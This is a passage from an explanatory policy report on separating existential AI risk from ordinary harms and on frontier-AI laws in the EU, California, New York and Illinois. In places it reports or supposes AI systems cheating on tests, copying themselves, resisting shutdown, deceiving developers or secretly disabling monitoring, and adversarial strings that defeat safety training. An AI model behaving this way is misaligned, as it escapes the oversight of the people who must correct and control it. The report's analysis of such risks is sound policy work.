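The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that began at the Bletchley Park summit, covers much of the same material as both annexes. The report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Loss of control is one of the malfunctions, along with unreliable products and bias.

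NIST borrowed this division from an interim version of the report as one possible way to sort its own twelve risks. NIST's malfunction group includes confabulation, bias and several other risks, but not loss of control. Whether the scheme includes loss of control therefore depends on what evidence the people using it require.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, is a clearer case of a government framework that covers both ordinary and extreme risks. It is guidance from Chinese cybersecurity and standards bodies, not a law, and it replaced a 2024 version. The framework separates flaws in the technology from dangers in how people use it and from the wider consequences of that use. The risks it lists include the spread of knowledge for making biological and other weapons, and AI that escapes human control.

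The framework also proposes grading risks by the setting in which people use a system, how intelligent the system is, and how widely people use it. This method resembles the severity-first approach because none of these factors is a probability. An assessor can give a powerful, widely used system a high grade without first estimating the chance of a disaster.

If the furniture retailer replaced the model in its CV-ranking tool with a much more capable one and kept using the tool for exactly the same job, the tool would stay in the same EU tier. Under the Chinese criteria, the change could raise the grade.

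## What are the reasons for keeping existential risk separate?

China's framework covers both bias and loss of control, so American and British officials did not have to separate them. Four possible reasons for doing so concern the risk itself: there are no past cases to learn from, the usual risk calculations don't work, the danger may come from a model's abilities regardless of how it is used, and different people can act on it. Two more concern public debate, since talk of extinction may distract people from present harms and may serve the interests of large AI companies.

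A reason to assess a risk differently is not always a reason to leave it out.

### No past cases to count

A regulator can check a few thousand decisions to see how often hiring software rejects qualified older applicants, but there are no past cases from which to estimate the probability of human extinction. If an assessor put both probabilities in the same column of a risk table, the extinction estimate would look as reliable as the measured rejection rate, even though it is a guess. NIST left "speculative risks" out of its profile for roughly this reason.

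Some critics think the whole case for existential risk is too speculative. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) re-examines two 2025 publications that predict with near certainty that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Both predictions require AI to rapidly improve itself, become superintelligent and turn out to have lethal goals. Even if each step were 80 per cent likely given the steps before it, the probability of all three would be about 51 per cent, which is well below near certainty but still substantial.

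Nuclear engineers faced a similar lack of evidence when they had to judge the safety of reactors before any had melted down. They can divide an accident into smaller failures and estimate the chance of each. Suppose a meltdown requires both a pump and its backup to fail, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of both failing that year is 1 in a million. If one flood could disable both pumps, the chance may be much higher, so engineers also need judgement about what isn't in the calculation.

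Computer scientist Stuart Russell recommended a similar approach for AI in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). He said a nuclear regulator might ask a company to show that its design would fail no more than once in 10 million years. He doubted that developers of language models could even guarantee that their systems would not copy themselves.

The comparison is limited because pumps break often enough for engineers to collect statistics, while nobody has an equivalent list of parts for loss of control. The pathogen scenario is somewhat easier to divide into parts, because testers can at least measure how much a model helps someone with a particular laboratory task.

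In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) uses the Space Shuttle to defend expert judgement. He recounts that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated about 1 in 100. Neither group had a large sample of launches. Two of the shuttle's 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers were much closer. Price argues that rough expert estimates are unavoidable when doing nothing is also a choice. His example also shows how unreliable they can be, since two groups working on the same spacecraft differed by a factor of 1,000.

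Evidence is also accumulating about some of the earlier steps towards loss of control. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) cites reports of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. None of the reported incidents came close to causing extinction, but they bear on whether developers can control their systems. The argument from lack of evidence was stronger in July 2024, when NIST published its profile.

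Price would put the burden of proof on those who dismiss the risk of extinction, and he thinks they need an exceptionally strong case. Criminal courts demand strong evidence from prosecutors because convicting an innocent person is a serious mistake, and wrongly dismissing an extinction risk would be far worse. But safeguards have drawbacks too, so his argument gives governments a stronger reason to investigate the risk than to require any particular safeguard.

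### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In the earlier chatbot example, one guessed probability of extinction can outweigh a hundred ordinary harms. The economist Martin Weitzman found a more extreme version of this problem in climate policy. Under the assumptions of his "dismal theorem" (*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, 2009), the expected loss from a possible catastrophe has no limit.

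If each disaster in a list is ten times as bad as the one before but only a twentieth as likely, it adds half as much to expected harm. The contributions are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and their total never exceeds 2. If each disaster is still ten times as bad but half as likely, the contributions are 1, 5, 25, 125 and so on, and their total grows without limit. Statisticians say that a distribution has a "fat tail" when the probability of extreme outcomes falls this slowly.

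Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simplified version of the theorem. Let *c* be people's consumption, as a share of today's level. Near zero, the probability density of *c* is roughly proportional to *c<sup>k</sup>*, where a smaller *k* means a fatter tail. The value that people get from consumption is

*U*(*c*) = *c*<sup>1−*α*</sup> ÷ (1 − *α*)

where *α* is greater than 1 and measures how strongly people dislike risk. As consumption approaches zero, *U* falls without limit. The expected loss is finite only if

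*k* + 2 − *α* > 0

Nordhaus contrasts two cases. The table shows the expected loss, ignoring constant factors, as an analyst includes worse and worse collapses:

| Worst collapse included | *k* = 1.5, *α* = 2.5 | *k* = 1, *α* = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption falls to 1% of today's | 0.99 | 18 |
| Consumption falls to 0.01% | 1.00 | 198 |
| Consumption falls to 0.0001% | 1.00 | 1,998 |

In the middle column, the analyst can safely stop after the first row. In the right-hand column, there is no safe place to stop.

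Weitzman expects fat tails because people have to estimate risks from limited data. If a quantity follows a bell curve and analysts know its true average and spread, a result five standard deviations above the average has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. If they have to estimate the average and spread from ten observations, the probability they should assign rises to about 1 in 2,000, under standard assumptions, because their estimates could be wrong.

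Weitzman avoided an infinite answer by putting a finite value on preventing the end of civilisation. He based this on the "value of a statistical life", which economists derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. His results depend heavily on the value he puts on preventing civilisation's end, which is presumably very large and nobody can measure.

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) replied that the theorem holds only under conditions that many uncertain situations do not meet. One condition, he later explained, is that people regard zero consumption as infinitely bad. On that assumption, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of it hitting the Earth were 10<sup>−1,000,000</sup>. Nordhaus considers this unrealistic and would treat extinction as extremely but not infinitely bad. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he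 was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

The strict theorem does not apply to a table of deaths from AI, because the total cannot exceed the 8 billion people alive. Counting future lives makes the total much larger, but it is still finite on estimates like Bostrom's. Extinction can still account for most of the total.

Nordhaus suggests asking a more practical question, which is whether the best policy keeps changing as analysts include rarer events. He imagines a building code that bans building within 100 metres of a fault, based on earthquakes with at least a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. If that distance barely changes when officials include earthquakes that are 10 or 100 times rarer, they need not worry much about the rarest ones. If it rises to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres as they include rarer earthquakes, they cannot find a best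 policy.

An AI regulator could do the same. It might require the same security for a model that could help design a pathogen whether the chance of extinction was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. In that case, it would not have to settle the probability before setting the requirement.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

If a safety budget is divided by multiplying each risk's probability by its harm, someone could claim any amount of it by describing a large enough catastrophe. A thought experiment called Pascal's mugging illustrates the problem. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a million lives in return. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a trillion, so you refuse. He then promises to save a trillion trillion lives. If you simply multiply probability by value, you should now hand over the wallet, although he has given you no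 new evidence.

One response is to cap the value at stake, as Nordhaus does when he treats extinction as a finite loss. Once the stranger's promise reaches the cap, a bigger promise doesn't strengthen his case. But someone has to choose the cap, and any lives beyond it add nothing to the total.

Another is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. But small risks can add up, as in the earlier example of a billion chatbot conversations, so a regulator that dismissed each one separately could miss a large total.

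Price responds by looking at who is raising the concern and what they know. He also denies that AI is a case of Pascal's mugging, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median estimate was a 5 per cent chance of outcomes such as human extinction if AI reached human-level intelligence. Price suggests a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk of one in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight, and the survey's median is 500,000 times as high.

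In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object that surveys like the one that produced the 5 per cent median treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and mask their uncertainty. They have a point, since someone can be good at building language models without being good at predicting extinction. But even if the median were 100 times too high, the true figure would be 1 in 2,000, and few people would accept a risk that high to the survival of humanity.

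Pascal's mugging is therefore a good reason not to base the whole budget on a guess, though it hardly justifies spending nothing on existential risk. A government could set aside a fixed amount for extreme risks and compare safeguards against those risks when deciding how to spend it. Choosing the amount would be a political judgement, but the government would not have to cut funding for testing hiring software whenever an expert revised a guess about existential risk.

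### Harm from what a model can do

The retailer's ranking tool is dangerous because of what the personnel team uses it for, but extreme harms may depend more on what a model can do. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system designed to create medicines. Researchers showed that people could easily repurpose it to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known ones. An official who looked only at the system's intended purpose would have classified it as drug discovery.

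A model's use might matter even less if people lost control of it. Swoboda and colleagues summarise an argument that an AI system with almost any long-term goal would have reasons to keep running and acquire resources, because both would help it reach the goal. If this is right, a sufficiently capable system could resist being switched off whether its job was curing cancer or selling chairs. Abilities can also be hard to separate. Grey and Segerie point out that an AI system that writes better code might also be able to write code to replicate itself.

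Even so, a dangerous ability usually needs an opportunity to cause harm. A model that can hack computers is less of a threat in a closed test environment than when it has internet access and a company's passwords. A regulator therefore can't ignore the system and its use, even for extreme harms.

Ordinary uses could also combine to cause a catastrophe. Russell told the Lords committee about simple pricing algorithms that learned to collude and charge high prices without communicating. He worried that AI systems talking to hundreds of millions of people might similarly make Western countries and China gradually more hostile to each other, until they fought a nuclear war without knowing why. A developer testing one model before release would probably not notice such an effect.

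This is therefore a reason to test models' abilities as well as sort their uses, but not a reason to leave all the small harms to use-based tiers and all the large ones to model tests.

### Who can act on the risk

A retailer that uses an AI tool to rank job applicants can test whether it favours younger people, have a recruiter review the rejections or stop using it. If the underlying model could escape human control, the retailer could cancel its contract, but the model would still exist. Only the developer can retrain the model or delay its release, and only governments can make all the competing developers take the same precautions.

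Russell's evidence included a fault that a customer could not repair. His research group and others had found that adding an unintelligible string of characters to a question could defeat a model's safety training, as could a specially altered picture of the Eiffel Tower. These tricks date from 2023, but customers of commercial models still depend on developers to correct such weaknesses.

Murray and colleagues advised NIST to group risks so that readers could act on them. They suggested grouping by stage of development, by the model's main ingredients (data, algorithms and computing power) or by the people who contribute to the harm. They favoured offering several groupings, because developers and companies that rent out computing power need different lists. Less overlap between risks also makes it easier to hold one person accountable for managing each risk.

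However, the severity of a risk does not always determine who is responsible for it. *AI-deploying organizations are key to addressing ‘perfect storm’ of AI risks* emphasises what organisations that use AI can do to prevent harm to society. For example, such an organisation can decide whether an agent may spend money or change software without approval. But employers cannot solve every case of hiring bias. If hundreds of them use the same biased model, each sees only its own applicants, so the developer is better placed to find and correct the fault.

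A government could list the duties of developers, deployers and public authorities under each risk, including existential risk.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Legislators have limited time, and discussing extinction leaves them less of it for problems such as biased hiring. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this "distraction argument" from media articles, including a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*. According to the argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and shifts the attention of companies and political leaders to the future, so people neglect the harms that AI already causes.

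The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people:

| Experiment | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 in the US |
| Study 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK |
| Study 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 in the US |

The researchers recruited people through the survey platform Prolific and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. One group read five news headlines and opening passages about existential risks, another read about immediate risks, and a third read about benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

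Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Participants in Study 2 instead rated how likely the outcomes were in the next ten years and how significant their impact would be. Those in Study 3 rated all three.

In Studies 1 and 3, reading about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If this had distracted people from immediate risks, their ratings of those should have fallen. The actual changes were:

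| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low *P* value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the values because they tested many hypotheses, and a few would probably seem to succeed by luck. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the only clear change was an increase in concern about immediate risks. The fall in Study 2 just missed the threshold and did not recur in the larger Study 3.

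Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally. This is surprising if the existential harm is human extinction, but many people may not use a ten-point scale to compare numbers of deaths.

These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make the public forget about bias or job losses, but weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage. Participants can also raise all their ratings at once, whereas a legislator with a full schedule has to cancel one hearing to add another. Hoes is more cautious than the paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense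 of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments do not settle the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

In a survey of 1,330 American adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. That result might encourage legislators to pass an AI law, but it does not show whether they would start with deepfakes, hiring or loss of control. Legislators also respond to party leaders, lobbyists and recent events.

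Policymakers' own documents are better evidence of what they focus on. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 18 available reports by AI committees in US states. Of these, 61 per cent mentioned discrimination or toxic content, but none discussed AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. Only about three mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. The reports also covered AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, so enthusiasm about the technology may have distracted the committees more than concern about extinction did.

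Priorities may have changed since then. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes growing concern in Washington, after several cyber incidents, that developers could lose control of their most advanced models. However, legislators can discuss several kinds of risk together. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a congressional roundtable in April where members raised data security and AI-generated pornography as well as fears of destruction. Neither account measures whether such fears reduced the time spent on present harms.

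Campaigners may find that warnings about extinction don't hold people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have not led to sustained public action. They find that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

### Whose interests does the category serve?

Critics suspect that large AI companies benefit from warnings about extinction. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising the product's power. It can claim that its engineers should write the rules because only they understand the danger. It may also prefer a debate about future superintelligence to one about the data it uses today. The *Nature* editorial, as quoted by Price, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

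Price replies that many of the scientists who share the concern are leading figures in the field, including academics such as Russell. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner, said he left Google so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Swoboda and colleagues add that academics, politicians and philanthropists, as well as technology executives, signed a 2023 statement calling for action on extinction risk. They also think the release of ChatGPT explains the boom in AI investment more simply than talk of extinction does. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so readers may want to be a little cautious about their arguments too.

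People who work for AI companies do not all take the same side, and a company can gain from dismissing a danger as well as from advertising it. Nick Clegg was a senior executive at Meta when he expressed scepticism about speculative predictions. Phil Blunsom, one of the sceptical witnesses before the Lords committee, was chief scientist at Cohere, which sells language models.

It is harder to say how many scientists are worried about existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in mid-2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, though the response rate was only 7.6 per cent. When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3 per cent named existential risk. Another 4 per cent of answers concerned alignment and control, which were counted separately. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation were each about three times as common as existential risk. The survey is decent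 evidence that existential risk was not most researchers' main worry, but it does not show how many of them took it seriously, because a researcher who saw a 5 per cent chance of extinction could still be more worried about misinformation.

The risk could be real whatever the companies' motives, which matter more for deciding who should manage it. If developers defined catastrophic risk, set the acceptable level and tested their own models, they could use the category to protect themselves. A public authority could prevent some of this by setting the limits itself and having independent scientists check the tests.

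### Separate methods or no entry?

Existential risk has no past cases and is hard to calculate, which are good reasons to assess it differently from hiring bias. Officials can study scenarios, estimate how likely each step in them is, and set a separate budget. The arguments about cause and responsibility support testing models and giving developers their own duties. None of these is a good reason to leave existential risk out, because a danger that officials cannot measure may still be large.

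The arguments about attention and legitimacy would need much better support to justify leaving existential risk out. Critics would have to show that official work on extinction takes time or money from work on present harms, or that the concern is little more than corporate publicity. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of distraction among the public, and publicity cannot explain why so many independent scientists share the concern. Nobody has measured the effect on legislators, so a government might still want to protect its staff and funding for present harms.

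## What rules apply to catastrophic risk once it is set apart?

Lawmakers in the EU and three American states have written separate rules for companies that develop the most capable AI models. The furniture retailer from the earlier example has no duties under these rules, whether it uses a language model to rank applicants or to write advertisements. The duties apply to the company that trained the model and stay much the same whatever its customers do with it.

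The EU put its rules in the AI Act, next to the use-based tiers. California, New York and Illinois passed separate laws that share most of their wording.

### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's term for these dangers is "systemic risk". Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk has three features:

- It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
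- It significantly affects the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale through the products and services that other companies build on the model.

The definition sets no minimum for deaths or financial damage, and the harm does not have to come from a single incident. Recital 110, which explains the lawmakers' intentions, gives examples such as major accidents, easier access to biological weapons, models that copy themselves, and problems keeping models under human control.

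The law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so as newer models improve, an older one could drop out of the definition even though it can still help someone make a pathogen. A fixed computing threshold partly makes up for this. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as one multiplication), a threshold that Levy and Perl also cite.

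A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of computing used in training, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy
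- the kinds of input and output the model handles, including biological sequences
- its results on tests of ability, its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses there have access to it
- the number of registered end users

So a fairly small general-purpose model that is unusually good with biological sequences could still come under the stricter rules. Someone would first have to identify the model, and the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to it.

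Article 55 gives providers of these models four extra duties. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 doesn't explain how to assess a systemic risk or how much of it is too much. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to fill in the details, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It is voluntary, but a provider can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act until harmonised standards are ready. The Safety and Security chapter, which is only for models with systemic risk, requires every signatory to assess four risks:

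| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making attacks or accidents easier to cause, or more damaging |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large or sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |

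The pathogen scenario belongs in the first row and the runaway model in the second, so no official has to decide whether either is too speculative to list. Signatories must also search for other systemic risks. They consider, among other characteristics, whether the harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse. This is the closest the chapter comes to the permanence in Bostrom's and Ord's definitions.

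For each of the four risks, a signatory must define risk tiers based on what the model can do. It may also use other measures, such as the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be one the model has not yet reached.

Suppose a developer defines three tiers for biology. A model in the first tier gives no more help than a search engine, one in the second can guide a student through known laboratory steps, and one in the third can help experts design a new pathogen. If the developer's latest model is in the second tier, it can already plan safeguards for the third. Once a model reaches the third tier, the developer has to define a fourth.

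The developer must then explain which tiers it would accept and why, allowing a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withholding the model, and then reassess the risk.

These requirements are much stricter than those a table of likelihood and severity would impose, and the developer can meet them without guessing the probability of extinction. But the developer chooses the tiers and the acceptable level of risk itself. Other industries often do this differently. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, gives the example of nuclear power, where national regulators define acceptable risk and operators must prove that their plants are safe enough. In the US, the probability of damage to a reactor's core must be below 1 in 10,000 per year,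 and the probability of a large radioactive release must be below 1 in a million per year. If 100 reactors were exactly at the first limit, there would be one case of core damage per century on average.

British regulation is closer to the Code because it relies less on numerical limits. Behrens and Özcan explain that a British operator has to show that reducing risk further would cost disproportionately more than it is worth. The regulator still needs enough expertise to reject a weak argument, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, lacks the decades of experience that nuclear regulators have from inspecting reactors.

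The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the Code's Commitment 8, which requires providers to assign four responsibilities within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Roughly, one group supervises the work, another manages the risk, another helps and monitors them, and another checks that the arrangements are adequate. All of them need enough staff, money, information and computing power.

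### Signatories and enforcement

The Code's first signatories, in the summer of 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act. Meta is still bound by Article 55 and has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

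The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not impose fines under these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, and restrict a model or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

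### One definition in three American states

The American laws define the danger more narrowly. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version in March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as a substantial overhaul that closely follows California's law. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

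The enacted text of SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most capable model will materially contribute to one of two results:

- death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property, not counting falls in share prices

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

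The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* set the same thresholds and cover the same three kinds of conduct. The threshold of 50 people was a political choice. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at 100, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

The threshold combines deaths with serious injuries, so an attack that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody is catastrophic under all three laws. If a model helped fifty criminals each kill two people in unrelated attacks, a hundred people would die, but no single incident would meet the threshold. EU lawmakers did not require the harm to come from a single incident, and the Code covers manipulation that builds up over months.

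All three states exclude harm from information that the public can already get elsewhere in a substantially similar form. A model that repeated a page from a chemistry textbook would therefore add no catastrophic risk. The exclusion helps a developer less if its model can explain why a user's experiment failed, because no textbook could do that.

### Which developers the states cover

The American state laws apply to "frontier developers", which train general-purpose models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This is ten times the EU threshold, so the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would have extra duties in the EU but none under the state laws. The total includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Under California's wording, a retailer that fine-tuned another company's very large model would not become a frontier developer, because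 it would not have used that much computing power itself.

The heaviest duties are for large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. In California, the duties divide like this:

| Duty | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, including its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
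| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect employees who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Summarise catastrophic risk assessments when releasing a model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |

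The last duty covers models that have not been released. Before selling a model, a developer may use it for months to write the company's own code, and the model could do harm if it escaped control during that time.

The safety framework has to describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. It also has to cover the possibility of a model getting around the developer's own oversight. Developers may use several tiers of thresholds but don't have to. New York's law is slightly stricter because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle these subjects.

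Under California's revenue test, a new company could raise billions from investors, train one of the world's most capable models and still not count as a large developer, because it has not sold anything. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but if it failed to do so, the state could not use the law's civil penalties, which apply only to large developers. New York's main penalties also apply only to large developers.

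### Reporting incidents

A "critical safety incident" in these laws can be any of four things:

- theft of, access to or tampering with a model's weights (its trained parameters) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually occurred
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

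Only the last category covers near misses. It excludes deception during tests designed to provoke deception, since developers would otherwise have a reason to avoid such tests. If a model secretly disabled its monitoring during ordinary work, the developer might have to report it even though nobody was hurt. If a developer lost control of a model and it deleted a customer's files without deceiving the developer or injuring anyone, the developer would probably have nothing to report.

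California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. In all three states, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Signatories to the EU's Code have between two and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm.

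The reports are exempt from public records laws. Californians will see only anonymised totals, in annual summaries starting in January 2027. The exemption protects trade secrets and keeps attackers from learning about weaknesses, but outside researchers can't learn much from the totals.

### Audits and penalties

Illinois's main addition is an annual independent audit. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of these models, can't have a financial interest in the developer, and receives the same fee whatever the result. Auditors can see unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid copying and require them to read everything on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

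An auditor would catch a company that promised to test for biological risks and then skipped the tests. But the auditor checks compliance with the law, which mostly requires the company to follow its own framework. A company with low standards could meet all of them and get a clean report while releasing a dangerous model.

New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services to run its law, and large developers pay for the office. They can't develop, deploy or operate a covered model in the state without filing a disclosure statement listing details such as their owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The office can also write rules on reporting. Illinois has a similar filing requirement. New York's law has no section on whistleblowers.

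California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and trivial for the biggest developers. A company that breaks its own published safety framework might worry more about losing customers and facing awkward questions in other lawsuits than about the penalty.

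| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing trigger | Over 10<sup>25</sup> operations (a presumption), or designation | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Harm threshold | "Significant impact", with no number | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as California | Same as California |
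| Single incident required? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Distinctive duty | Evaluate models and reduce systemic risks | Publish and follow a safety framework | Framework plus disclosure statement | Framework plus yearly independent audit |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
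| Start | August 2025; Commission's powers from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will operate their models in all of them.

Congress could still change this. The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, also covers only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it would have barred states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors outlined a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC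 Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the main federal attempts to override state AI laws so far have not been statutes.

### Extinction above the threshold

None of these laws names human extinction in its definition of the risk, but they can still cover it because their thresholds have no upper limit. A pathogen that killed everyone alive would far exceed California's threshold for deaths. Such a case would usually meet the law's other conditions too, since the model would have given expert help with a biological weapon and the deaths would come from one release.

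This approach puts severity first, but it still requires some judgement about probability, because the risk has to be "foreseeable and material" and the definitions give no figure for that. Since the threshold is "more than 50 people", a developer has to assess the model's help with biological weapons if an attack that kills a few hundred people is foreseeable, even if it argues that extinction is too remote to be foreseeable or material.

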